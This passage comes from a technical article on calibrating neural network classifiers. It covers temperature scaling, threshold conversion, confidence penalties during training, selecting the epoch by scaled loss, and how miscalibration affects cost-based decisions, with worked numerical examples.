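| B | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.300 | 0.380 | 0.260 | 0.060 |

The confidences are 0.450 for A, 0.400 for B and 0.380 for C. At $T = 0.3$, A's confidence rises to 0.594 and B's to 0.771, so B overtakes A. The calculation raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 and divides by the new total. Before the division, A has 0.0698 for its top class and 0.0472 for the runner-up, which is still a large share of the total. B has 0.0472 for its top class and only 0.0047 for each of the other three.

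The next table adds a lower temperature to the three that Kubaty and colleagues use.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.896 | B, C, A |
| 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.771 | 0.575 | B, A, C |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.380 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.296 | 0.299 | A, C, B |

The formula explains the first and last rows. At a very low temperature, the term for the closest rival dominates the sum, so the order depends on the lead over the runner-up. B leads by a factor of 2, C by 1.27 and A by 1.13. At a very high temperature, the weaker rivals matter too, because $e^{-g_j/T}$ is close to $1 - g_j/T$ and the order depends on the total of all the gaps, which is 3.8 for A, 2.5 for C and 2.1 for B.

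The last row is more relevant to an overconfident network, whose fitted temperature is above 1. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a similar example with only three classes. One input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. The first has higher confidence than the second at $T = 1$ (0.576 against 0.512) but lower confidence at $T = 3$ (0.411 against 0.428).

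Rabanser and Papernot nevertheless expect swaps to be rare. They argue that a swap requires finely tuned logits, since two inputs' confidence curves, plotted against temperature, cross only at isolated points. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the fitted temperature does not have to equal the crossing point for the inputs to swap. Images A and B swap at a temperature of about 0.59, and B stays ahead at all lower temperatures.

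The measured effects are still small. In experiments on CIFAR-100 with three kinds of network, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling clearly improved ECE but hardly changed how useful confidence was for choosing which answers to accept. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, measured how well a 50-layer network could reject doubtful CIFAR-100 images. Its score fell from 93.96 to 93.62 out of 100 after scaling with a single temperature. A drop of a third of a point is negligible for most purposes, but it shows that the order of examples does change on real data, since with a fixed order the score could have changed only through rounding.

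### A fixed threshold needs converting

Temperature scaling can change decisions that depend on a fixed confidence threshold, even when it preserves the order of examples. Suppose a two-class system accepts an answer automatically when its confidence is at least 0.85. An input with a logit gap of 2.2 has a confidence of 0.90 at $T = 1$, so the system accepts the answer. At $T = 2$, the network gives the same answer and the input keeps its place in the ranking, but the confidence is 0.75, so the system passes the input to a person.

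To keep the old decisions, the threshold has to go through the same transformation as the confidences. A confidence of 0.85 corresponds to a logit gap of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. Halving the gap gives 0.87, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.70. In general, a threshold $t$ becomes

$$t' = \frac{t^{1/T}}{t^{1/T} + (1-t)^{1/T}}$$

With a threshold of 0.70, the system accepts the input at 0.75 and treats every other input as it did before scaling.

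Whether to convert the threshold depends on why the team chose 0.85. If they settled on it by trial and error because it sent a manageable number of cases to reviewers, converting it keeps that workload the same. But if 0.85 means that an accepted answer should have at least an 85% chance of being right, the threshold should stay at 0.85. If the scaled confidence of 0.75 is accurate, scaling has corrected a wrong decision to accept the input.

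With more than two classes, no exact conversion exists, because inputs with the same confidence before scaling can have different confidences afterward. The new score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. *Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities* (2022) plots scores before and after scaling, and the points form a cloud instead of a curve. With ten classes and $T = 2$, for example, a confidence of 0.85 becomes 0.70 if one other class holds the remaining 0.15, but only 0.44 if all nine share it equally. A team that wants to keep its workload the same must therefore choose a new threshold on held-out data, such as the one that accepts the same share of cases, though the accepted cases may differ.

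### What other post-hoc methods preserve

Other post-hoc methods can correct errors that a single temperature cannot, but most of them give up one of its guarantees.

| Method | What it fits | Top answer | Order of examples by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | Always kept | Kept with two classes, can change with more |
| Platt scaling (two classes) | A slope and a shift | Can change | Can change |
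| Matrix scaling | A matrix and a shift for each class | Can change | Can change |
| Histogram binning | One value per bin | Can change if applied class by class | Ties within bins, possible reversals between them |
| Input-dependent temperature | A rule that computes $T$ for each input | Always kept | Can change, even with two classes |

Platt scaling takes the logit $z$ of one class, such as spam, and replaces it with $az + b$. Temperature scaling is the special case where $b = 0$. The shift $b$ is useful when a network overestimates one class and underestimates the other, which no temperature can correct. But it also moves the boundary between the classes. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a message with a logit of −0.3 changes from "not spam" to "spam".

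The shift can also change how the answers rank by confidence. Before the shift, a message with a logit of −1.2 is classified as "not spam" with a confidence of 0.77, and one with a logit of 1 is classified as "spam" with a confidence of 0.73. Afterwards, the confidences are 0.67 and 0.82. A rule that withholds the least confident answers may therefore withhold different ones. As long as $a$ is positive, Platt scaling preserves the order of messages by their probability of being spam, so it doesn't affect a filter that ranks messages by that probability.

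Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes. It has the form $Wz + b$ described above, with 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. When Guo and colleagues fitted these parameters to the 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 images, the 110-layer network's test error rose from 27.83% to 38.77%. Vector scaling, which allows each class only its own multiplier and shift, left the error at 27.82%. Vector scaling can change the top answer, but here the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so it behaved almost like a single temperature. Mattei and Loureiro note that later work made matrix scaling competitive by regularizing it carefully.

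Histogram binning sorts held-out predictions into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the observed frequency of correct answers there. If answers between 0.8 and 0.9 are right 74% of the time, 0.81 and 0.89 both become 0.74. Merging predictions in this way can raise the refinement error, which temperature scaling never does. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for systems that abstain, because the choice among tied answers is effectively random. They also say that binning preserves order between bins, but the version that Guo and colleagues describe does not require this, so chance can reverse two neighboring bins. Isotonic regression requires that values never decrease as confidence rises, which prevents reversals but still allows ties.

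Binning keeps the top answer if it adjusts only the confidence in that answer. Guo and colleagues binned each class separately to recalibrate all the probabilities. This sometimes changed which class had the largest probability, and the test error of the 110-layer network rose to 34.78%.

Input-dependent temperatures keep the top answer, because dividing an input's logits by any positive $T$ preserves their order. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) uses this property to add flexibility without losing accuracy. The order of inputs by confidence is no longer fixed, even with two classes. If an input with a logit gap of 3 gets a temperature of 3 and one with a gap of 2 gets a temperature of 1, the scaled gaps are 1 and 2, so the second input now ranks above the first.

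Such reordering can help if the temperatures carry new information. Joy and colleagues trained a small module that sets each image's temperature by estimating, from the network's internal features, how typical the image is of each class. On CIFAR-10, the module generally gave animals higher temperatures than vehicles, which suggests it had learned that animals are harder to classify. Because it uses the features as well as the logits, it can distinguish images to which the network assigns identical probabilities, so it could in principle also reduce the refinement error.

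For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, a single temperature reduced ECE from 5.76% to 3.76%, and input-dependent temperatures reduced it to 2.95%. On the rejection test, the 50-layer network scored 93.96 unscaled, 93.62 with a single temperature and 94.03 with input-dependent temperatures. The input-dependent version clearly improved on the single temperature, but its lead over the unscaled network is smaller than the variation between training runs.

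## Preventing overconfidence in training or correcting it afterwards

A team that wants accurate probabilities can change the training to prevent overconfidence, or train as usual and correct the confidence afterwards. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) found in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* that doing both often gives worse calibration than correction alone. Networks that they trained with a penalty on confidence were much better calibrated than ordinary ones before temperature scaling, but mostly worse calibrated after it. They conclude that overconfidence in the raw network need not hurt if post-hoc calibration follows.

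### Three penalties on confidence

Label smoothing changes the training labels. Ordinary cross-entropy compares the network's output with a label that puts a probability of 1 on the true class. Label smoothing takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of that probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the target is 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others. The loss on a training example is then lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.955/0.005), or about 5.3, so training no longer pushes the logits apart without limit.

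The smoothed loss is no longer proper. If a class has a true probability of 0.80, the loss is lowest when the network assigns it a probability of 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.005 = 0.765. Label smoothing therefore builds in some underconfidence, which can offset the overconfidence from overfitting. The right amount of smoothing depends on how overconfident the network would be without it.

Focal loss keeps the labels but gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. If $p$ is the probability of the true class,

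$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 3$, the weight is 0.125 at $p = 0.5$ and only 0.001 at $p = 0.9$, so raising the confidence above 0.9 lowers the loss very little.

The L1 penalty adds a charge for the size of the logits themselves:

$$L_{1} = -\ln p + \alpha \sum_{k} |z_k|$$

A larger $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ or $\alpha$ means a stronger penalty.

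### The comparison before and after scaling

Wang and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on the image data sets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the last of which contains photographed house-number digits. They also trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts on 20 topics. They trained with each loss on each data set five times, then fitted a temperature on held-out examples. The table gives the average ECE in percent, with 15 bins, before and after temperature scaling.

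| Data set | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Before temperature scaling, every penalty gives a lower ECE than cross-entropy on every data set. A team with no labelled data to spare for recalibration would therefore do better with a penalty, at least by this measure. After scaling, cross-entropy has the lowest ECE on all three image sets. Its fitted temperatures range from 1.82 to 4.18, while those for label smoothing and focal loss are close to 1 or below it, so scaling corrects little in those models.

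The choice also affects accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the network was right on 64.64% of test images with cross-entropy and 60.36% with focal loss. Someone who chose focal loss for its raw ECE of 2.34% would lose more than four points of accuracy and, after both networks were scaled, also have a higher ECE. On 20 Newsgroups, focal loss reduced accuracy from 72.85% to 59.17%. The other two penalties lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points on any data set and sometimes raised it slightly.

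The table has two exceptions. On 20 Newsgroups, the L1 penalty has the lowest ECE after scaling, 2.71% against 3.11% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing is only 0.02 points behind cross-entropy, far less than the variation between runs.

The design also puts the penalties at some disadvantage. The researchers tried several strengths of each penalty and kept the one with the lowest ECE on the test data *before* scaling, so the figures after scaling are not the best each penalty could achieve. This changes at least one result. On 20 Newsgroups they kept $\gamma = 5$, and focal loss did worse than cross-entropy after scaling, but in a later experiment focal loss with $\gamma = 1$ did better than cross-entropy. The objection is weaker for label smoothing, because more smoothing gave a worse ECE when they tracked five strengths through training with the best possible temperature at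 every epoch.

### What the penalties take away

Wang and colleagues argue that the penalties erase information about how hard each example is. A network usually learns easy examples before hard ones. While it is still fitting the hard ones, a penalty lowers its confidence on the easy ones, which makes the two difficult to tell apart. The average confidence may then match the average accuracy even though the confidence is wrong for particular groups of inputs.

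A hypothetical two-class example shows how this can make temperature scaling fail. Half of the inputs are easy and half are hard. Both networks get 95% of the easy inputs right and 65% of the hard ones.

| Network | Confidence on easy inputs | Confidence on hard inputs | ECE | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.997 | 0.775 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Penalized | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

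The ordinary network is overconfident on both easy and hard inputs, and all its logit gaps are exactly twice what they should be, so a temperature of 2 corrects them. The penalized network starts with a lower ECE, but it is underconfident on easy inputs and overconfident on hard ones. Raising the temperature would help only the hard inputs, and lowering it would help only the easy ones. The best compromise, a temperature of about 0.89, leaves the ECE unchanged.

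The reliability diagrams for CIFAR-10 show part of this pattern, since the networks trained with label smoothing or the L1 penalty were still overconfident in their low-confidence predictions after scaling. In another experiment, training on more CIFAR-10 images made the network more accurate and lowered the best strength of each penalty. One would expect this if the penalties work mainly by moving the average confidence towards the accuracy.

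They also looked for the lost information directly. For each training image, they recorded the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly, as a measure of how hard the image was. With cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and differed to some extent between images learned early and late. With label smoothing or the L1 penalty, the largest logits covered a narrow range and differed little between these images. This is only suggestive, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the largest logit without changing the confidence.

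A network can also have a poor ECE after temperature scaling without having lost information. In the invented example, histogram binning could correct the penalized network's outputs by replacing 0.90 with 0.95 and 0.70 with 0.65, because the network still separates easy inputs from hard ones. If it had output 0.80 for every input, that information would be lost even though its ECE would be zero.

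Histogram binning narrowed the gap in the real experiments. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing had an ECE of 2.54% after temperature scaling, against 0.95% for cross-entropy. After binning, the figures were 0.94% and 0.74%. Cross-entropy still had the lowest average ECE on all four data sets, including 20 Newsgroups, though several of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Much of the penalties' disadvantage therefore seems to come from distortion that a single temperature can't correct. Comparing the networks by a proper loss after recalibration would test more directly for lost information, because that loss estimates their refinement error.

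Label smoothing can make confidence a poorer signal of errors, and Kalampalikis and colleagues found that it can also make unfamiliar images harder to detect from confidence. They compared confidence on SVHN test images with confidence on images from other data sets. The SVHN image had the higher confidence in 94.8% of pairs after ordinary training and in 80.6% after label smoothing. Label smoothing lowered the figure by a similar amount on CIFAR-10 but raised it slightly on CIFAR-100.

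If penalizing confidence hurts the final calibration, rewarding it might help. Wang and colleagues tested this with an inverse focal loss:

$$L_{\text{inverse}} = -(1+p)^{\bar\gamma}\,\ln p$$

Here the weight grows with $p$, the network's confidence in the true class. As $p$ approaches 1, the loss becomes $2^{\bar\gamma}$ times as steep as cross-entropy, or eight times with $\bar\gamma = 3$, so training keeps raising confidence on easy examples. Before temperature scaling, the networks were usually even more overconfident than those trained with cross-entropy, as intended. After temperature scaling, they were better calibrated than the cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with similar accuracy.

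The benefit depended on the dataset. Cross-entropy did well on SVHN, the easiest of the four tasks, and mild focal loss did best on 20 Newsgroups, which has the fewest training examples. A large $\bar\gamma$ also reduced accuracy on 20 Newsgroups. With histogram binning instead of temperature scaling, the inverse loss helped on CIFAR-100 but not on SVHN or CIFAR-10. The results give stronger support for tolerating overconfidence before recalibration than for deliberately increasing it.

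### Choosing the epoch by the loss after scaling

If recalibration is going to follow, the same reasoning applies to the decision of when to stop training. The usual rule keeps the epoch with the lowest loss on validation data, the labelled examples set aside for such choices. But that loss includes a calibration error that scaling will later remove, so the rule can reject a network merely because its logits are too large. Berta and colleagues turn their proposal to select by refinement error into a practical procedure:

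1. After each epoch, fit a temperature on the validation set.
2. Record the validation loss at that temperature.
3. Keep the epoch where this scaled loss is lowest.
4. Apply temperature scaling to the network from that epoch.

The loss after temperature scaling only estimates the refinement error, because a single temperature may not remove all the calibration error. A more flexible method would remove more but could overfit the validation set. Temperature scaling fits only one number, and it overfit so little that fitting and scoring on the same validation examples worked as well as cross-validation.

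To test the procedure, they trained an 18-layer residual network and a wide residual network ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They applied temperature scaling to every network at the end, so only the choice of epoch differed.

| Data set and network | Test loss, epoch chosen by raw loss | Test loss, epoch chosen by scaled loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer | 1.015 | 0.983 |
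| CIFAR-100, wide | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| SVHN, 18-layer | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| SVHN, wide | 0.109 | 0.109 |

On CIFAR-100, the loss fell by about 3% while accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer network's accuracy also rose from 94.6% to 95.1%, but choosing the epoch by Brier score did just as well without fitting a temperature. On SVHN, the choice made almost no difference.

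They also trained boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular data sets, in which each example is a row of numbers and categories. They used the scaled loss to choose the model's settings as well as the epoch. This lowered the final loss in most cases on the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on the smaller ones were too noisy to show a clear advantage. Selecting by scaled loss tended to keep a later epoch than selecting by raw loss, and logits have often grown further by then. Selecting by accuracy also tended to keep a late epoch, but it often gave a poor loss even after scaling, so training longer is not an advantage in itself.

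### When one temperature is not enough

Correcting overconfidence after training depends on the logits still holding the information that scaling needs. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that in some settings the logits lack this information. Their theorem covers networks that fit every training label with a large logit gap, on tasks with many classes where some inputs could belong to more than one class. It also assumes that the logit of the labelled class changes little close to many of the training examples.

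Suppose there are 100 classes and some images are equally likely to be labelled A or B. Near a training image labelled A, the network gives A a much larger logit than any other class. B gets about the same small logit as the 98 irrelevant classes, because that one label doesn't distinguish B from them. Raising the temperature lowers the probability of A but spreads the difference about evenly over the other 99 classes. At best, these images get a probability of 0.50 for A and about 0.005 for each other class, including B, which should also have 0.50.

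The theorem measures the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities for each input and the network's. In the example, this is ½ ln 99, or about 2.3. In general, if a fixed share of the inputs is ambiguous, the error grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of classes, as it would if the network gave every class the same probability. This holds even for the ideal temperature, chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities.

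This standard is stricter than calibration. In the example, the network gives A a confidence of 0.50 and is right half the time, so its ECE on these images is zero. The divergence also counts information missing from the network's output, which temperature scaling cannot supply. The missing probability of B still matters to anyone who uses more than the top answer.

Overlap between classes is not enough to cause the problem. Recalibration depends on whether the logits still reflect how ambiguous an input is, not on how large they are. In the Gaussian model described earlier, the classes overlap, but one temperature corrects every input because the linear classifier's logit shrinks steadily as an input becomes more ambiguous. The networks in the theorem have memorized the label of each ambiguous training example, so a large logit gap no longer indicates a clear case.

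As a remedy, Chidambaram and Ge study Mixup, an existing training method that blends pairs of training examples and their labels. A blend of 70% of one image and 30% of another gets 0.7 of the first label and 0.3 of the second. The network is therefore trained to output intermediate probabilities between an example labelled A and a neighbor labelled B. Chidambaram and Ge also extend Mixup to blend more than two examples at once. Under further assumptions about the data, they prove that the error of this extension stays bounded however many classes there are.

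Their comparison of Mixup with temperature scaling is doubtful, although it seems to favor Mixup strongly. In one test, a 50-layer network had to separate two overlapping Gaussian classes in 300 dimensions. With moderate overlap, its test loss was 3.73 after temperature scaling, compared with 0.75 for Mixup. A network that always outputs 0.50 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a high enough temperature brings any two-class network arbitrarily close to that output. The fitted temperature was therefore far from the best one. It was also far from the best one on CIFAR-10 with half of the training labels changed, where the loss after scaling was 5.95 and equal probabilities for all ten classes would give 2.30.

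The code used to fit the temperature may be the cause. Chidambaram and Ge followed the original 2017 implementation, and Berta and colleagues found that existing implementations sometimes settle on a poor temperature because of how they set the step size. This does not affect the theorem, which assumes the ideal temperature, but the experiments don't show how far a properly fitted temperature would fall short of Mixup.

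### Training methods from 2026

The two 2026 methods mentioned earlier change the training to improve calibration without the loss of accuracy that focal loss caused on CIFAR-100. The objective of Morosini and colleagues, called CalMO, adds two terms to cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{CalMO}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_r R_{\text{rob}} + \lambda_s R_{\text{smooth}}$$

To compute $R_{\text{rob}}$, the training program alters each image slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then measures how much the network's probabilities change. $R_{\text{smooth}}$ measures how steeply the margin of the true class changes with the pixels. Both terms penalize margins that are large for the training images but much smaller for slightly altered versions of them. Unlike the L1 penalty, they don't directly penalize large logits.

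The researchers tested CalMO on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network and four optimizers. One optimizer, SAM, looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. The table shows ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

| Optimizer | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.081 (75.2%) | 0.082 (81.0%) | 0.029 (78.0%) | 0.056 (80.1%) |
| AdamW | 0.061 (80.7%) | 0.059 (85.8%) | 0.042 (80.5%) | 0.045 (83.2%) |
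| Muon | 0.065 (80.3%) | 0.045 (82.4%) | 0.025 (78.7%) | 0.019 (81.7%) |
| SAM | 0.020 (85.0%) | 0.067 (86.2%) | 0.089 (84.0%) | 0.017 (85.8%) |

CalMO improves on cross-entropy in both respects with every optimizer, although focal loss has a lower ECE than CalMO with SGD and AdamW. With SAM, a model trained with cross-entropy is already close to calibrated, and label smoothing and focal loss make the ECE three to four times as large, probably by making the model underconfident.

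These figures don't address Wang and colleagues' argument, because the comparison leaves out temperature scaling. An ECE of 0.019 is good for a network without scaling, but cross-entropy followed by scaling reached 0.0095 on CIFAR-10 in their experiments, though with a different network and longer training. The accuracy gains may also depend on the fixed budget of 10,000 training steps, which left all the networks well below the 90% that the 2021 network reached. CalMO is also slower, because it has to search for a harmful alteration of every image at every step.

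Kalampalikis and colleagues compare their joint training with methods applied after training. In the simplest variant, the final layer's learning rate was one hundredth of the other layers' rate. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from the ordinary network's 65.04% to 70.46% and lowered test loss from 2.98 to 1.08. Temperature scaling lowered the ordinary network's loss only to 1.78.

That baseline also looks weak. Temperature scaling lowered the ordinary network's ECE only from 26.56% to 18.88%. In the 2021 experiments, it lowered the ECE of a network with similar accuracy on the same benchmark from 19.53% to 1.35%. The 2026 study also used the original code for temperature scaling, so a poorly fitted temperature may again explain part of the difference. The ordinary and jointly trained networks also used different learning rates, so the gain in accuracy may not come from slowing the final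 layer.

On CIFAR-10, the same variant reduced accuracy from 90.50% to 89.94% and matched the temperature-scaled network's loss of 0.38. Post-hoc matrix scaling did better than either, with a loss of 0.28 and an accuracy of 90.74%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, joint training had a higher loss than ordinary training with temperature scaling, 1.57 against 1.19, and its accuracy was more than five points lower.

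Joint training has a clearer practical advantage when a network performs many tasks, because it needs no held-out data and no separate calibrator for each task. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, one network predicted 40 attributes such as "big lips". Temperature scaling required 40 fitted temperatures, while joint training needed the one extra learning rate. Joint training also raised average accuracy from 89.88% to 90.81% and had a slightly lower loss than the scaled network (0.21 against 0.24).

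## When a wrong probability still gives the right decision

Many decisions do not depend on the exact probability. If a mail program moves a message to the spam folder whenever the probability of spam is above 0.70, it moves the message at both 0.97 and 0.80, so stating 0.97 where 0.80 is correct does no harm. Whether an overconfident network leads to bad decisions therefore depends on the threshold, which depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes is.

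### How costs set the threshold

Suppose someone has to choose whether to act before knowing if an event will happen. Acting when it does not happen is a false alarm and costs $C_{FP}$. Failing to act when it does happen is a miss and costs $C_{FN}$. Correct choices cost nothing. If the event has probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when

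$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}} = t$$

The decision threshold $t$ depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two kinds of error. If the harms are equal, $t$ is 0.5, and the rule is to choose the more probable class. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure, which makes the threshold 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) assign a loss of 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 to getting caught in the rain without one, so taking the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is above 0.1. The threshold applies to the probability of the event, not to the confidence in the top answer. If a network answers "no rain" with a confidence of 0.85, its predicted probability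 of rain is 0.15, which is above the threshold, so the umbrella is still worth taking.

### Miscalibration matters when the threshold lies in the gap

Take all the inputs for which a network states the same probability $p$, and let $q$ be the share of them in which the event happens. If $p$ and $q$ are on the same side of the threshold, someone who trusts $p$ takes the same action as someone who knows $q$. If the threshold lies between them, the person who trusts $p$ takes the wrong action for the whole group. The extra cost per case is the difference between the expected costs of the two actions:

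$$\bigl|\,q\,C_{FN} - (1-q)\,C_{FP}\,\bigr| = (C_{FP}+C_{FN})\,|q-t|$$

For a fixed threshold, miscalibration does harm only when the threshold lies between the stated and the true probability. The amount of harm depends on the distance from the true probability to the threshold, not on the size of the miscalibration. If the threshold is 0.80 and the true probability is 0.79, stating 0.99 is an error of 20 percentage points, but it does very little harm because acting is almost as good as not acting.

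Suppose an overconfident predictor gives a probability of 0.1 in half of all cases and 0.9 in the other half. The event happens in 30% of the first group and 70% of the second, so the ECE is 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the user acts on the second group and not on the first, which is also the best choice with the correct probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7.

The result changes if acting pays 1 when the event happens and loses 4 when it does not, while not acting pays nothing. A miss costs the forgone gain of 1 and a false alarm costs 4, so the threshold is 0.8. The user acts on the cases at 0.9, with these average payoffs:

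$$\text{expected: } 0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5 \qquad \text{actual: } 0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$$

The user expects to gain 0.5 per case but loses 0.5 instead. With the correct probability of 0.7, the user would not act and would lose nothing. Temperature scaling with $T \approx 2.6$ corrects both groups, as long as the threshold stays at 0.8. Converting the threshold too would preserve the old decisions and their losses.

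The next table covers other thresholds for the same predictor, with costs scaled so that $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ add up to 1.

| Threshold | Action at the stated probabilities | Action at the true probabilities | Average extra cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Act on both groups | Act on both groups | 0 |
| 0.20 | Act on the second group | Act on both groups | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | Act on the second group | Act on the second group | 0 |
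| 0.80 | Act on the second group | Act on neither | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | Act on neither | Act on neither | 0 |

Overconfidence causes losses when the threshold for acting is between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.9. At the high thresholds, where false alarms do a lot of harm, the user acts too readily. At the low thresholds, the user skips easy precautions because the event seems less likely than it is.

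A threshold of 0.5 is safe for an overconfident two-class network only if the network's answers are right more than half the time at every level of confidence. If answers given with 0.6 confidence are right only 45% of the time, 0.5 lies between the stated and the true probability, and the user would do better to reverse those answers. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it never changes the top answer.

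A calibrated network can still lead to bad decisions. The one in the first section assigned a probability of 0.80 to its answer for every photograph but got only 60% of the blurred ones right. Someone who accepts only answers with at least a 70% chance of being right would wrongly accept its answers for the blurred photographs. Recalibration would not prevent this, but a network that assigned lower probabilities for blurred photographs than for sharp ones would.

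Miscalibration can also mislead a user who takes the right action. At a threshold of 0.5, a user who trusts the overconfident predictor's probabilities expects mistakes in 10% of cases, but they occur in 30%. That user will budget far too little for mistakes and overestimate the system's value when deciding whether to buy it.

### The loss for one user and for the worst-placed user

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) formally measures how much miscalibration harms decisions. In its opening example, an underconfident predictor gives a 0.4 chance of rain on half the days and 0.6 on the other half. It actually rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the ECE is 0.2. A person who takes an umbrella when the predicted chance of rain is at least 0.5 loses nothing, because correcting the probabilities would not change the choice on any day.

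For a single decision task, Hu and Wu measure how much the average payoff would rise if every stated probability were replaced with the observed frequency. Let $U(a,y)$ be the payoff of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $a^*(p)$ be the best action if the probability is $p$. The loss for that task is

$$\mathrm{CFDL}_U = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U(a^*(q),y) - U(a^*(p),y)\,\bigr]$$

With two actions, the calibration fixed decision loss (CFDL) is the extra loss derived above, averaged over all cases. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest CFDL over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of actions.

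For the predictor that states 0.1 and 0.9, the worst task has three actions: bet on the event, bet against it, or decline to bet. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one pays 0, and declining pays 0.89. Someone who trusts the predictor expects 0.90 from betting, so they bet every time and receive 0.70 on average, 0.19 less than from declining. As the payoff for declining approaches 0.90, the loss approaches 0.20, which is this predictor's CDL. With only two actions, the loss can't exceed about 0.11. Hu and Wu prove that the loss in the worst two-action task is always at least half the CDL, so checking one threshold after another gives a reasonable approximation of the CDL.

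The CDL is related to the ECE by

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2 \le \mathrm{CDL} \le 2\,\mathrm{ECE}$$

The upper bound holds because a probability that is wrong by $d$ shifts the user's estimate of any action's expected payoff by at most $d$. The user may overestimate the chosen action by up to $d$ and underestimate the best one by up to $d$, so they lose at most $2d$. Averaged over all predictions, the loss is at most twice the ECE. The lower bound comes from a task in which the user reports a probability and receives 1 minus its Brier score. There, miscalibration lowers the expected payoff by exactly the average squared gap between stated and true probabilities, which is at least the square of the ECE.

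Two predictors adapted from Gopalan and Hu show how far apart these bounds are. Both have an ECE of 0.05:

- The first always states 0.50, and the event happens 55% of the time. If the threshold is just above 0.50, the user never acts. With a payoff of about 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, the user gets 0.45 instead of 0.55. The CDL is 0.10.
- The second spreads its probabilities evenly from 0.05 to 1, and each is 0.05 too high. At any threshold, only the predictions less than 0.05 above it lead to the wrong action, and their true probabilities are close enough to the threshold that each mistake costs little. The CDL is less than 0.003.

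The possible damage differs by a factor of more than 30, although the ECE is the same. The difference between ECE and CDL also matters when a forecaster must predict a long sequence of outcomes that an adversary may choose. Hu and Wu give an algorithm whose expected CDL over $T$ rounds shrinks at a rate of about $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, a rate that earlier work had proved impossible for ECE.

Someone who knows the task can measure the loss for it directly, but the provider of a model with many unknown users cannot. Gopalan and Hu point out that people may use the same rain forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella, hold a party outdoors or turn off the sprinklers. Each decision has its own threshold, so a forecast error that is harmless for one user can lead to a large loss for another. If the forecast is perfectly calibrated, no user can do better with it than by treating its probabilities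 as true. If it is not, a user with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses at most the CDL on average by trusting them. Because this bound covers every such user, it can be far too pessimistic for a particular one. The CDL is 0.20 for the predictor that states 0.1 and 0.9, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing.

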